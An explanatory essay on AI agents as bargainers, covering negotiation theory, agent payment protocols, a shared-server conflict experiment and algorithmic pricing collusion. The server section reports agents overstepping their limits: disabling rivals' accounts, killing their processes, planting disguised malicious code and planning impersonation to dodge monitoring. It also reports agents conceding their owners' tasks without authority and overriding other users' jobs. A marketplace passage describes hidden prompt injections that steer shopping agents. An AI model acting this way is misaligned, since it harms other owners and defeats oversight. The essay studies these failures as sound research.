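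### Finding a trade and dividing the gain

To make a deal, agents have to find a trade that benefits both owners and then agree on a price. In Project Deal, an employee sold the same broken folding bike to the same buyer in two versions of the market. The price was $65 when Opus represented the seller and $38 when Haiku did.

Suppose the seller would have accepted anything above $30 and the buyer would have paid up to $100. The trade then creates $70 of value whether the price is $38 or $65. At $38, the seller gains $8 and the buyer gains $62. At $65, each gains $35. The stronger agent moved $27 from the buyer to the seller without increasing the total. Once two agents have found a trade, setting its price is zero-sum, however well they communicate.

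Agents can sometimes increase the gains from a deal by bargaining over several things at once. Wyse and colleagues give the example of two people who prefer different fruit and can both benefit by swapping apples for oranges. But someone who would give ten oranges for an apple has a reason to pretend to value apples less, in the hope of giving only five.

Anthropic's estimates suggest that owners could get into an arms race over price. Each owner gains by switching from Haiku to Opus, whatever the other does, if the stronger agent costs less than the $2 or $3 it would save a buyer or earn a seller. But if both switch, the price rises by only 23 cents. They would both be paying for stronger agents to trade at almost the same price, so, as in the prisoner's dilemma, both would be better off if neither switched.

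The extra cost could be worthwhile if stronger agents found more trades. Opus agents made two more deals per person than Haiku agents, but this doesn't show that they increased the total, because the two were competing and the Opus agents may have taken deals from the Haiku agents. The four versions of the market produced 782 deals in total, or about 196 each. The real market, which had only Opus agents, produced slightly fewer than that average.

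### The case for cheap bargaining

Some trades never happen because arranging them would cost more than they are worth. In 1937 the economist Ronald Coase drew attention to the costs of using markets, such as the effort of learning prices and negotiating terms. In 1960 he argued that if bargaining were free, people whose activities conflicted could agree on whatever arrangement was worth most to them together, whichever of them the law favored.

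When two robots needed the same charging bay, for example, a payment could have given their owners a joint gain of 6. The owners would not have bothered to arrange it if doing so took time worth more than 6 to them, but agents that can negotiate for a few cents could have made the deal.

Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues argue in *The Coasean Singularity?* that software agents could cut these costs dramatically. An agent can negotiate with many people at once, start months in advance and continue long after a person would have given up. Deals that are now too small to haggle over would become worthwhile. Agents could also reduce some inequalities. Someone who buys a home once a decade usually faces professionals who do it every day, and an agent that has learned from many transactions could make up for the buyer's lack of experience.

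Agents might also make it safer to ask for information. A job applicant may avoid asking about maternity leave because the question could count against her. If both sides committed their agents in advance to ask every legally permitted question, asking would reveal nothing about her.

Shahidi and colleagues also describe problems that could arise when agents make bargaining easier. When applying for a job takes almost no effort, employers may receive so many applications that they struggle to find the right person, which also hurts well-matched applicants. A shopping platform's agent may steer customers towards what benefits the platform. And if agents bargain better with more computing power, owners with more money may be able to buy an advantage.

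### What private information costs

Even free negotiation would not give owners a reason to reveal how much they are willing to pay or accept. Myerson and Satterthwaite (1983) studied one seller and one buyer, each of whom knows what an item is worth to them but not what it is worth to the other. They proved that if the two cannot be sure in advance whether a trade would benefit both, no bargaining procedure can meet all of these conditions:

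- They trade whenever the buyer values the item more than the seller does, and never otherwise.
- Neither expects to lose by taking part.
- Each is doing the best they can, given how the other behaves.
- Nobody else puts money in.

The theorem covers every possible procedure, including a conversation of any length between two agents. *Efficient Mechanisms for Multi-Asset Bilateral Trading* (Figueroa, 2026) describes private information as a serious obstacle to agreements that would benefit both sides, and making messages easier to send does not remove that obstacle.

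A standard example shows how much is lost. Let *v* be the item's value to the buyer and *c* its cost to the seller, meaning the least the seller would accept. Each is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, in hundreds of dollars. If the two traded whenever *v* exceeded *c*, their average joint gain per encounter would be

∫₀¹ ∫₀ᵛ (v − c) dc dv = ∫₀¹ v²/2 dv = 1/6, or $16.67.

Now suppose both name a price at the same time. If the buyer's bid is at least as high as the seller's asking price, they trade at the price halfway between the two. In one equilibrium of this game, the buyer bids 2*v*/3 + 1/12 and the seller asks 2*c*/3 + 1/4 whenever a trade is possible.

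A buyer who values the item at $60 therefore bids $48.33. An honest bid of $60 would lead to more trades but at higher prices, reducing the buyer's average gain from $6.13 to $4.59. A seller whose cost is $40 has a similar reason to exaggerate and asks for $51.67. These two do not trade, although any price between $40 and $60 would have benefited both.

The bid reaches the asking price only if *v* − *c* is at least 1/4, so the two trade only when they would jointly gain $25 or more. Writing *d* for *v* − *c*, which has probability density 1 − *d* when it is positive, their average gain is

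∫ from 1/4 to 1 of d(1 − d) dd = 9/64, or $14.06.

Myerson and Satterthwaite showed that no procedure can do better in this example without breaking one of the other conditions. The table also includes a simpler procedure, in which the price is always $50 and each side can only accept or refuse.

| | Encounters that end in a trade | Average joint gain |
|---|---|---|
| **Every beneficial trade happens** | 50% | $16.67 |
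| **Best possible bargaining** | 28% | $14.06 |
| **Fixed price of $50** | 25% | $12.50 |

Even the best procedure misses 44% of the beneficial trades, but these are the least valuable ones, so it loses only 16% of the possible gain. Much of the Coasean argument therefore still holds. If haggling took $20 worth of two people's time, they would lose money on average. Agents that bargained for pennies could secure most of the gain, though they would still miss many smaller trades that would have helped both owners.

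The size of the loss depends on the market. If every possible buyer values an item more than every possible seller does, one fixed price between the two ranges eliminates the loss. In a market with many buyers and sellers, each has less influence over the price and less to gain by bluffing, so the loss can shrink almost to nothing. The loss from private information is largest when two parties can deal only with each other, as when neighbours argue about noise. Many of the conflicts that easier bargaining is supposed to settle are of this kind.

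Language-model agents may also be more open than the theory assumes. In Project Deal, the cowboy's agent began its search for a bike by saying that it had up to $100 to spend. Such openness can help agents find trades, but it also lets the seller learn how high a price to try for. Agents could avoid the problem if they could prove what an item was worth to their owners. They may be able to prove that someone else has made a better offer, but personal value is much harder to verify.

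### A simulated market of restaurants and builders

Project Deal had few participants, and most of them knew one another. At Microsoft, Bansal, Hua and colleagues (2025) simulated a larger and less friendly market in *Magentic Marketplace*. Customers' agents looked for Mexican restaurants or building contractors, and each business had its own agent. The larger version had 100 customers and 300 businesses, and the smaller one had 33 customers and 99 businesses.

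Each customer wanted one to three items and one or two other features, such as outdoor seating. The customer's agent could search a directory, ask businesses questions, receive offers and pay. The customer valued an order that met every requirement at twice the average price of the items, and any other order at nothing. The customer's score was this value minus the price paid.

The agents were good at asking for missing details. When the researchers gave each customer's agent the three best matches, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash came close to the highest possible total score. When the agents had to search for themselves, the stronger models did better than picking the cheapest business with the right items and ignoring the other requirements, but worse than picking at random among businesses that met every requirement.

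Customers did worse when their agents had more businesses to choose from. When the number of search results rose from three to 100, customers' total score fell by 4.3% with GPT-4o, 44% with GPT-5 on its minimal reasoning setting and 65.4% with Claude Sonnet 4. Most models contacted only a few businesses however many they could see. Gemini 2.5 Flash contacted all of them, but this did not improve its choices.

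The agents also tended to accept the first offer they received, choosing it 60–100% of the time and rarely choosing the third. This gave the fastest business a 10- to 30-fold advantage in most tests. Bansal and colleagues warn that businesses might then compete on speed instead of price or quality. The result would be less worrying if the offers were equally good, because the customer would gain nothing by waiting. The businesses were identical in a companion test of whether the order of search results mattered.

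Some businesses tried to manipulate the customers' agents with invented awards, fake reviews, health scares about competitors or text disguised as instructions to the agent. Claude Sonnet 4.5 resisted almost all of these attempts. GPT-4o and two smaller open models often sent every payment to the manipulative business when its description contained hidden instructions. A weak agent can therefore cost its owner much more than a few dollars in overpayment. These models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may do better.

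The scores measure only the customers' side. If an agent finds a cheaper restaurant that is just as suitable, the customer's gain is the restaurant's loss, as with the folding bike. But an order that doesn't meet the customer's needs wastes a chance for both sides to benefit from a better match.

### What the protocols in use provide

Both experiments ran inside one organisation's software. Agents from different companies need a common way to find one another, exchange messages and pay. In April 2025 Google launched Agent2Agent (A2A), a protocol for finding other agents and exchanging messages with them. Google has since handed it to the Linux Foundation, a non-profit that hosts open software projects. More than 150 organisations support it, according to the Linux Foundation's *A2A Protocol Surpasses 150 Organizations, Lands in Major Cloud Platforms* (2026). The Agentic AI Foundation's *A2A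 joins AAIF's open agentic stack* (2026) reports that Huawei uses it to connect the assistant on its phones to agents inside other companies' apps.

Under A2A, an agent publishes a card that describes what it can do and how to reach it. Another agent can then send it a task, track the task's progress and receive the result. *A2A v1.0* (Ghumare, 2026) explains that neither agent can see the other's model, memory or plans. The first stable version, released in March 2026, lets agents sign their cards digitally. A signature can confirm whose agent it is, but not whether the agent is honest or competent.

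The Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) deals with authority to spend. AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* gives the example of a customer who wants an agent to buy a pair of shoes once the price drops below $100. The purchase would work as follows:

1. The customer approves the conditions on a screen that no language model controls, and this creates signed authorisations called mandates.
2. The agent finds the shoes, and the shop signs a checkout that states the items and the price.
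3. The agent signs its own mandates for that particular checkout and payment.
4. The shop and the payment companies check that the purchase meets the customer's conditions, and refuse it if it does not.
5. They return signed receipts, which either side can later use as evidence.

Ordinary software with fixed rules runs the checks, because AP2's designers treat the shopping agent itself as a possible attacker. A manipulated agent could still choose a bad pair of shoes, but it should not be able to spend $300 on them.

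The spending limit is also private information that a bargainer would want to hide. Under AP2, the limit goes in the payment mandate, which is sent to the payment companies, and agents should disclose only what each check requires. But a shop that processes its own payments could learn a customer's limit, though only after signing the price, and might charge that customer more next time.

| | A2A | AP2 |
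|---|---|---|
| **Identity** | Signed cards for agents | Signed proof of what the customer authorised |
| **Messages** | Standard formats for tasks, progress and results | Mandates and receipts only |
| **Payment** | Not included | Checks against the customer's limits |
| **Enforcing promises** | Not included | Blocks unauthorised payments and keeps evidence, but does not settle disputes |

AP2 therefore makes the customer's spending limit binding but not the shop's promise to deliver. Stone, who has proposed adding an escrow service, points out that AP2 does not define what counts as confirmation of delivery or how anyone would verify it. If the shoes never arrive, the customer has a signed record of the order but still has to get the money back through the card company or a court. If the shop's agent promised free returns while bargaining but the promise was not included in the signed checkout,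 AP2's record would not show it.

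## Agents given incompatible tasks on one server

Agents that share a computer may not know about each other until their work starts to disappear, whereas agents that trade in a market know that the others act for somebody else. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026), which also covers price-fixing and the tendency of identical agents to act alike, includes an experiment that tested what agents do after their work starts to disappear.

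### Three agents and one backend

The researchers ran three copies of the same Claude model in Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. Each copy had its own virtual machine, or simulated computer. A fourth virtual machine held a backend, the part of an online service that users don't see, written in the programming language Python. The researchers told one copy to move the backend to Rust, another to Go and the third to TypeScript, without telling any of them about the others. They did 120 four-hour runs per model.

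The agents had administrator rights on the shared machine, so any of them could cut off the other two. Anthropic based the design on something it had seen in real use. However, the researchers created this conflict deliberately, so the results don't measure how often such conflicts happen.

Only one of the three agents could have the backend, as with the charging bay that two delivery robots both needed. But fighting over the backend could take the service down, which would leave all three worse off.

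### How the conflicts grew

The agents got in one another's way as they tried to install their own versions. All the models that Anthropic tested quickly treated this as deliberate obstruction and responded with sabotage. Agents disabled one another's accounts, ran scripts that repeatedly found and shut down rival programs, and planted malicious code disguised as another agent's work. One Opus 4.6 agent planned to make its Rust backend identify itself as the TypeScript one so that the TypeScript agent's monitoring software would not interfere with it.

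The agents had misread one another's motives, and each defensive step made the misreading look correct. As an invented example, suppose an agent thinks there is a 10% chance that whoever removed its program is hostile. It then finds a script that keeps shutting the program down, and judges that a saboteur is 20 times as likely to have left such a script as a colleague with a different assignment. By Bayes' rule, the odds of hostility rise from 1:9 to 20:9, or a probability of about 69%. Yet the other agent may have written the script only because the first agent had removed its work. In the actual experiment, the agents seem to have been suspicious almost from the start.

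Some agents also gave unselfish reasons for using force. A Mythos Preview agent recognised that revoking the others' access could harm "real colleagues", but weighed this against the risk of an endless fight that would make the service unusable.

### Force, passivity or truce

Anthropic classified each run as ending by force, by passivity or in a truce, or as never settling. The table separates two kinds of truce that Anthropic counts together. Its last column relies on the assumption that an agent left in control finishes its work.

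| Ending | What happens | Which owner gets the requested language |
|---|---|---|
| **Force** | One agent locks the others out | The owner of the agent that wins |
| **Passivity** | All but one give up | The owner of the agent that remains |
| **Truce by standing down** | All agree to stop | None, until somebody decides |
| **Truce by contest** | All agree to let a test decide | The owner of the agent that wins the test |
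| **Not settled** | The agents keep fighting | None reliably |

Most runs with the older models, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, ended by force or never settled. Opus 4.8 and the two Mythos models usually reached some kind of settlement within two hours. With Mythos 5, about 118 of the 120 runs (98%) ended in a truce.

That figure understates Mythos 5's use of force. In some runs with Mythos 5 and Mythos Preview, one agent ended the conflict by force, then reversed its actions and agreed to a truce. Anthropic counts these runs as truces because they ended in one. If the agents had belonged to different companies, even a lockout of a few minutes would have been a security incident for the companies that lost access. Anthropic notes that models that are better at carrying out tasks can also use force sooner, so greater ability doesn't by itself make an agent more cooperative.

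### What ended the fighting

Agents stopped fighting when they recognised that the others had different instructions and were not hostile. They had no messaging system, so they left notes on the server they were fighting over, in text files and in the comments that accompany code changes. In many of these runs, they apologised, removed their malicious code, explained the conflict and asked for a human to step in. One Opus 4.8 agent wrote that its peers had acted with integrity while it had "behaved badly".

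If an agent leaves a note claiming it has orders to use Go, the note alone is weak evidence, because a saboteur could write the same thing. But the other agents can check the claim against the code. A working backend in Go would support it, since an agent that only wanted to cause damage would have little reason to write one.

Anthropic suspects that the models differ in how consistently they consider other agents' points of view, and it blames the worst behaviour of Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 on their repeated failure to do so. It bases this explanation on what the agents did and wrote. A more direct test would be to tell only some agents at the start that the others had different instructions, and compare how often fights broke out.

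Once the agents understand one another, they have less reason to retaliate, but they still have three target languages for one backend. They can choose a language themselves or leave the choice to somebody else.

### A contest with a likely winner

In several runs with Mythos 5, the agents chose a language themselves by holding a contest. They compared how well the application performed in each language and let the winner take over the backend. In the case Anthropic describes, the agent working in Rust reasoned that Rust would probably win and called its proposal "self-serving but genuinely principled". It looked for measures that would seem neutral enough for the others to accept, and reminded itself not to appear to be choosing one that favoured Rust. The Go and TypeScript agents lost, handed over the backend and abandoned their users' instructions.

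Performance is a sensible test, but it favors Rust, which is known for speed. Go or TypeScript might have won a contest over how easily a particular company's staff could maintain the code. Suppose each owner values getting the requested language at 10, and Rust has a 90% chance of winning while the other two have 5% each. The contest is then worth 9 to the Rust agent's owner and 0.5 to each of the others, whereas drawing lots would be worth about 3.3 to each owner. The total is 10 either way, so once the agents have agreed to stop fighting, choosing the criteria is zero-sum, much like setting the price of the folding bike.

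Accepting an unfavourable contest can be better for the losing owners than an endless fight, but their agents could also have proposed other criteria, asked for a random draw, or stopped and waited for instructions.

In a separate test, Anthropic found that newer models were better at using contradictions between reports to identify which of several sources was unreliable. That skill might not have helped the losing agents, because the Rust agent could argue for its contest without saying anything false.

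### Whether peace served the owners

*The Agents Called a Truce. Why Did the Users Still Lose?* (2026), a commentary on the experiment, concludes that the truce succeeded but the delegation failed. The Go and TypeScript owners didn't get the language they requested, just as if their agents had lost by force. The contest was still better than force because it spared the server further damage and chose the winner by the quality of the software instead of by which agent locked out the others.

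How serious the failure was depends on who owned the agents. If three employees of one company had given contradictory orders by mistake, the company would need only one good backend, and a performance test might be a reasonable way to choose it, though the company might have had a reason other than speed for preferring TypeScript. If the agents had worked for three different companies, two of those companies would have lost something they had never authorised their agents to give away.

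Economists would call this a principal-agent problem, in which an agent acts for someone else, the principal, but knows things the principal doesn't and may want something different. *Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems* (Rauba, Cepenas and van der Schaar, 2026) applies the idea to AI agents and uses "agency loss" for the gap between what the principal intended and what the system did. The paper focuses mainly on agents that secretly pursue their own goals. The losing agents here may have had no such goals. They abandoned their instructions to keep a promise to the other agents, although nothing enforced it. If the rule that *Who May Release an Agent's Promise?* recommends for promises also covered instructions, only the Go agent's owner could have released it from the task.

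Training may also make agents too ready to concede. *Whose Side Is Your Agent On?* (2026) points out that developers mostly build and test agents to serve a single user directly. They give much less attention to agents that must defend an absent owner's interests against whoever they are talking to.

Making agents stick more firmly to their instructions could bring back the sabotage. Anderson describes this as a difficult trade-off in *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*. Developers want agents that stay focused on their own tasks instead of adopting a group's, but they don't want agents so determined to finish that they take extreme action.

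### Calling in a human

An agent can avoid both faults by stopping and asking, which leaves the decision with the owners. They have options that their agents may not, such as paying for a second server, compensating whoever gives way or deciding that the language doesn't matter much. The agents could also have shown the owners the test results for all three versions to help them choose, instead of treating the contest's result as binding.

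Asking takes time, and there may be no one available to answer. The agents need something safe to do while they wait, just as a car keeps to its original path while asking for a better one. They could restore the Python backend, store their new versions separately and leave the live service alone.

A human who relies on an agent's account may also approve what the agent prefers. Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts' judgment calls* (2026) describes a trial in which 50 professional analysts worked on a statistical problem with Claude Code. The researchers randomly assigned an option for the agent to favour, and the analysts chose that option 86% of the time. Three agents with competing arguments might correct for one another's bias, but agents that have already made a deal may all recommend the same thing. The owners would be better protected if they heard each agent's case before the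 agents agreed on a winner.

*The Agents Called a Truce* argues that the system should enforce limits that agents cannot negotiate away. An agent without administrator rights could not have locked out the others, and a rule that halts work after repeated overwriting would have ended the conflict early. Someone other than the agents should also judge whether they have done what the users wanted. A company can easily impose these limits on a server it controls, but companies that share a server first have to agree on who can stop the work and who decides what happens next.

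### If the agents really had different owners

The researchers wrote all three sets of instructions, so no real owner lost anything. Each run used identical copies of one developer's model, and their shared habits may have made agreement easier, as in the contract tests that paired each model with itself. A Mythos 5 agent that met a Sonnet 4.6 agent might have offered a truce and been locked out. Anthropic expects more varied behavior from agents in real use, because they will have different backgrounds and will not all be Claude models.

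*Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) came closer to testing separate owners. It gave each simulated user their own agent and compared the results with those of a single agent that served everyone. In one set of tests, between four and 16 researchers' agents shared an overnight computing budget that was too small for all their jobs. The table shows the value of the work completed, as a share of the best possible result.

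| | Opus 5 | Sonnet 5 |
|---|---|---|
| **One agent for everyone** | 64% | 32% |
| **Separate agents that can exchange messages** | 30% | 12% |
| **Separate agents that cannot** | 7% | 2% |

A channel helped a lot in these tests, but separate agents still achieved less than half as much as one agent that knew everybody's needs. Adding a team leader, an extra agent with no jobs of its own, improved results for teams of every size. Colleagues might accept a leader that pursues the greatest total value, but rival companies would first have to agree on how much each company's work is worth.

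GPT and Qwen agents stopped or scaled back other users' jobs without consent between 3.9 and 7.1 times per run on average, compared with 0.59 times for Sonnet 5 and never for Opus 5. Runs with this interference usually produced more total value than runs of the same scenario without it, so a group can score high even when some agents override other people's requests. All the agents in a team ran on the same model, so agents on more considerate models never competed for the budget with agents on less considerate ones.

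Truthfulness would also matter more. Paliskara and colleagues found that agents sometimes made unsupported claims about other people. On the shared server, an agent could invent a strict instruction from its owner to get a better deal. Its code might show that it was working in Go, but not whether its owner would refuse any other language.

A fuller test would use agents from several developers and give each one a real owner with a reason for wanting a particular language. Some owners would be easier to reach than others, and some agents would have a communication channel from the start. Researchers could afterwards ask each owner whether they would have accepted the deal their agent made. *Agents of Chaos*, by Shapira, Sap and colleagues, reports a live study on a similar scale, in which 20 researchers spent two weeks interacting with agents that had email, chat and persistent memory.

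## Pricing algorithms that learn to keep prices high

Economists have found in simulations that fairly simple learning programs that set prices for rival shops can settle on prices well above the competitive level, although nobody told them to cooperate. Such programs usually exchange no messages, but each can see what the others charge. The agents that fought over a server, by contrast, had to leave one another notes before they could stop fighting.

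For over a century, US law has mostly fought high prices by banning deals between rivals, as Quanta Magazine's *The Game Theory of How Algorithms Can Drive Up Prices* (2025) explains. When pricing programs arrive at high prices by trial and error, regulators have no deal to find. Researchers disagree about how the programs arrive at these prices and whether "collusion" is the right word for it.

### How Q-learning sets a price

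Q-learning, which Watkins proposed in 1989, is a way for a program to learn by trial and error which action pays best in each situation. A seller's program keeps a table with a row for every situation and a column for every price it could charge. The situation might be the two prices that it and its rival charged in the last round. Each cell, written Q(s, a), holds the program's current estimate of all the profit it will earn, now and later, if it charges price a in situation s and chooses well afterwards. In each round, the program does the following:

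1. It finds the row for the current situation.
2. It usually charges the price with the highest value in that row. Sometimes it explores, which means that it picks a price at random, because otherwise it might never discover that a price is better than its early estimates suggest.
3. It observes its profit, π, and the new situation, s′.
4. It updates the cell it has just used and leaves all the others alone.

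The update rule is

new Q(s, a) = (1 − α) × old Q(s, a) + α × [π + δ × max over a′ of Q(s′, a′)].

The learning rate, α, is the weight the program gives to new evidence, and δ is the discount factor, as in the repeated prisoner's dilemma. The last term is the value of the best price in the new situation.

In an invented example, α = 0.15 and δ = 0.95. Both sellers have been charging a high price, and the program's cell for charging it again holds 110. The program charges it again, earns 6 and reaches a situation whose best cell holds 118. The new estimate is 6 + 0.95 × 118 = 118.1, so the cell moves 15% of the way there, to about 111.2. If the program had undercut its rival, it might have earned 9 at once but reached a situation whose best cell holds only 105, because the rival tends to cut its own price next. The estimate would then have been 9 + 0.95 × 105 = 108.75. Over many rounds, undercutting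 ends up with a lower value in the table than the high price, although the program has no concept of a rival, an agreement or a punishment.

### The founding experiment

Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, had two such programs compete in a simulated market, selling slightly different products that each cost 1 to make. The competitive price was about 1.47, and the monopoly price, which would have maximised the sellers' joint profit, was about 1.9. Each program chose from 15 prices across this range and slightly beyond it, and kept a record of only the two prices from the last round. Each therefore had 15 × 15 = 225 possible situations and a table of 225 × 15 = 3,375 cells.

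The programs began by choosing prices entirely at random. The chance of a random price in round t was e^(−βt). In the main case β was 0.000004, so the chance fell to about 67% after 100,000 rounds and 2% after a million. Learning counted as finished once neither program had changed its preferred price in any situation for 100,000 rounds.

To measure the result, the researchers used an index they call the profit gain:

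Δ = (π − πᴺ) / (πᴹ − πᴺ),

where π is the sellers' average profit after learning, πᴺ is their profit at the competitive price and πᴹ is their profit at the monopoly price. Full competition gives 0% and a perfect cartel 100%. The two sellers in the earlier market example made nothing at a price of 40 and 450 each at 70, so a profit gain of 85% would mean 382.50 each.

The researchers tried 10,000 combinations of α and β, and the average profit gain was between 70% and 90%. The table shows how the gain changed when they altered the main case.

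| Market | Average profit gain |
|---|---|
| **Main case: two identical sellers** | 85% |
| **Three sellers** | 64% |
| **Four sellers** | 56% |
| **One seller's costs are a quarter of the other's** | 71% |
| **Demand varies unpredictably** | 70–80% |
| **One seller enters and leaves at random** | Below 60% |
| **100 possible prices instead of 15** | 70% |
| **Sellers care much less about the future (δ = 0.35)** | 16% |

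Even the 16% in the last row is partly due to the limited choice of prices, since charging the nearest available price above the competitive one would give about 12%. Programs without memory also priced almost competitively. These are the two cases in which theory predicts that sellers cannot sustain high prices by threatening to punish each other.

The researchers then tested whether the programs punished price cuts. After the programs had finished learning, the researchers forced one to cut its price for a single round, to the level that would earn it the most in that round. The other program responded by cutting its own price. For example, when both had been charging 1.78, it dropped its price to about 1.54. Both then gradually returned to their old prices, usually within five to seven rounds. The program forced to cut its price ended up worse off in more than 95% of cases, and the average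 loss was 3–4% of its long-run profit.

The programs never learned the unforgiving rule from the repeated prisoner's dilemma, under which one defection ends cooperation for good. Calvano and colleagues point out that under this rule, one program would eventually have undercut the other while exploring, which would have kept both prices low from then on.

Klein (2021) found similar behaviour among Q-learning programs that take turns setting prices. In that model, each price lasts two rounds, and a program chooses its price based only on its rival's current one. Calvano and colleagues doubt that this fits sellers whose software can change a price at any moment, and note that being unable to change a price for a while may itself make coordination easier. Together, the two studies suggest that the result doesn't depend on whether sellers set prices at the same time or in turn.

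### Evidence from German petrol stations

Since August 2013, Germany has required petrol stations to report every price change in real time so that drivers can find cheap fuel. The same data let a station's software track all its rivals' prices. *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* (Assad, Clark and colleagues, 2024) uses these records to study what happened after pricing software that learns became widely available to stations in 2017.

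The stations did not disclose whether they used it. Clark and Ershov (2023), two of the researchers, explain in an article with the same main title that they inferred this from four aspects of a station's pricing: how many times a day it changed its price, how fast it reacted to rivals, and how strongly it responded to the price of crude oil and to local weather. For each aspect, they looked for the week when it changed most sharply. If at least two of these breaks fell within four weeks of each other, they counted the station as an adopter. About 20% of stations qualified, and most of the breaks came in the summer of 2017.

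Stations that adopted the software might have earned more anyway, for instance because they had better managers. To address this, the researchers predicted each station's adoption from the share of its brand's stations that had adopted, because a brand's head office may subsidise new technology for reasons unrelated to one station's circumstances. The results would be misleading if a brand that promoted the software also changed its stations' margins in another way at the same time.

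Adopting pricing software raised petrol stations' margins, the gap between retail and wholesale prices, by about 15% on average. The effect was much weaker at stations with no local competitor, which should also have benefited if the software only predicted demand better. In markets with two or three stations, margins rose only if every station had adopted the software. Margins in those markets were almost 40% higher than in markets where no station had adopted it, an increase similar to that from known cases of coordination between human petrol sellers.

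Prices may not stay high if only one station adopts pricing software. Suppose station A's software matches any price cut within minutes, while station B's manager checks prices once a day. B has little to gain by undercutting A. But A can undercut B and keep the extra customers until the next day, so A has no reason to keep its price high. Undercutting stops being worthwhile for both stations only if both respond quickly.

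In a 2021 draft, Assad and colleagues reported behaviour that fits this explanation. In two-station markets where both stations had adopted pricing software, a station became more likely to match its rival's price cuts immediately, but no more likely to follow its rival's increases. Margins started to rise only about a year after both had adopted the software, as they might if it had to learn that undercutting is unprofitable.

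This is good evidence that pricing software reduced competition where rival stations also used it, but much weaker evidence of how it did so. The researchers never saw the programs. They do not know whether stations in the same market used the same supplier, and they say they know of no direct evidence of anticompetitive behaviour by any of the companies.

### Do the programs punish, or do they miss an opportunity?

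Prices can also stay high because programs fail to learn that they could earn more by undercutting. Asker, Fershtman and Pakes found large profit margins even among Q-learning programs that had no memory, or that maximized only the current round's profit. Punishment cannot deter such programs, so they must have failed to find a more profitable price.

Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2023), in *Algorithmic collusion*, call such cases "spurious" collusion and trace them to how the programs explored. Those programs tried different prices because every cell in their tables started with an unrealistically high value, not because they sometimes chose at random. When a program tried a price and earned less than the table predicted, it lowered that one cell and moved on to another price. Exploration stopped once the estimates matched actual profits, even if the program had never learned what undercutting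 would now earn.

To test this, the researchers compared both ways of exploring in a market where the product cost 1 and customers would pay up to 2. Programs without memory that explored at random settled at about 1.07, the lowest available price above cost. Those that started with inflated values stayed far above that price. Programs that had a memory and gave heavy weight to future profits earned more than 80% of monopoly profits even when they explored at random, so poor exploration of this kind does not explain the 2020 result.

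In *Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence*, Lopes de Moraes and De Losso (2026) rebuilt the 2020 market and again found high prices and an apparent punishment after a forced price cut. They then switched learning off, tested the trained programs further, and found that the return to high prices was not a selective response to undercutting. They conclude that the programs are deterred only from a price cut that no profit-maximising seller would choose, and that prices stay high because the programs never try the cuts that would be profitable.

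Some earlier findings support them. In 92% of the sessions that Calvano and colleagues ran in 2020, prices returned to the same high level from every possible starting point. Epivent and Lambin later pointed out that the programs respond with a "punishment" to a rival's price increases as well as its price cuts, although a cartel would have little reason to discourage increases.

Other findings are harder to explain as an accidental return to high prices. After a small forced price cut, both programs dropped their prices below the cut price before raising them again, whereas prices that were merely drifting back would not first move further away. Calvano and colleagues also calculated that, in their main case, switching to the best possible reply to its rival would have raised a program's profit by only about 0.2% on average. High prices appeared in every replication described here, but the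 reason for them remains unclear.

### Can they learn fast enough?

With exploration and learning rates in the middle of the range that Calvano and colleagues tried, the programs took an average of 850,000 rounds to finish learning, or about eight years if they set a price every five minutes. Few companies would let a program experiment on their customers for that long, and the market would change in the meantime.

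Part of the delay comes from updating one cell at a time. *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing* (2026) identifies another cause. A rival choosing prices at random cannot reward or punish anyone, so the best reply is whatever price earns most in that round. The programs therefore cannot learn a cooperative strategy until most of the exploration is over. The paper also shows that a more advanced class of programs can learn collusive prices much faster than Q-learning, though only in some runs. Frick had already found fast learning in programs that adjust a pricing rule directly instead of filling in a table.

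Prices also start to rise long before the programs finish learning, and the delay of about a year in Germany suggests that real software may need far less time than the simulations did. Researchers have since studied sellers that run on language models, partly because these need no lengthy training in each market (Garra 2026, *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents*).

### Does it take identical programs?

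In the main experiments, both sellers ran the same kind of program and learned side by side. Calvano and colleagues found that the programs learned strategies almost entirely specific to their partners. When they paired finished programs with new partners, the average profit gain fell from 85% to about 20%. With further learning, the gain recovered most of the way in less than a tenth of the original learning time.

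Pricing programs of different kinds are less able to keep prices high. When Keppo and colleagues paired a Q-learning program with a language model for 1,000 rounds, prices ended only 2–8% above the competitive level, compared with 22% for two copies of the language model. They suggest that such mismatches could help explain why German margins rose only where every station had adopted software. This explanation requires that the adopting stations used compatible programs, which nobody has established.

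Identical programs can also raise prices for a reason that has little to do with strategy. Hansen, Misra and Pai showed that two copies of a program with no randomness test the same prices at the same time, so neither collects data on what it would earn by undercutting the other.

However, variety does not reliably protect against high prices. *Algorithmic Collusion is Algorithm Orchestration* (2025) cites evidence that collusion breaks down when programs meet new opponents, and points out that programs in simulations can experiment for free, while a real seller would lose money on every foolish price. But its results also support the view that prices can rise when sellers have unequal technology. Hansen and colleagues describe a model by Brown and MacKay in which sellers know exactly how customers will respond but update their prices at different times. The difference in timing alone can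 move prices away from the competitive level.

### High prices without threats

*Algorithmic Collusion Without Threats* (Arunachaleswaran, Collina and colleagues, 2024) proves that forbidding programs that retaliate against price cuts would not be enough to prevent high prices, because prices can stay high without threats. The paper models two sellers, a learner and an optimiser, with no production costs. In each round, a buyer takes one unit from the cheaper seller at any price up to 1, so the monopoly price is 1 and the competitive price is close to 0.

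The learner uses a standard "no-regret" algorithm. Over a long period, such an algorithm earns, on average, at least as much as the best single price would have earned against the prices that its rival actually charged. In symbols, after T rounds the shortfall,

max over p of [u(p, q₁) + … + u(p, q_T)] − [u(p₁, q₁) + … + u(p_T, q_T)],

grows more slowly than T, where pₜ and qₜ are the learner's and the optimiser's prices in round t, and u is the learner's profit. This is a sensible goal for any seller and involves no plan to influence the rival.

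The optimiser draws its price from the same probability distribution in every round, whatever happened in earlier rounds. Suppose every price between 0 and 1 is equally likely. If the learner charges p, it makes the sale whenever the optimiser's price is higher, which happens with probability 1 − p, so it earns p(1 − p) on average. This is highest when p is 1/2. Once the learner settles on that price, it earns an average of 1/4 per round and the optimiser earns 1/8. The buyer pays 3/8 on average, although the competitive price is close to zero and neither seller has threatened the other.

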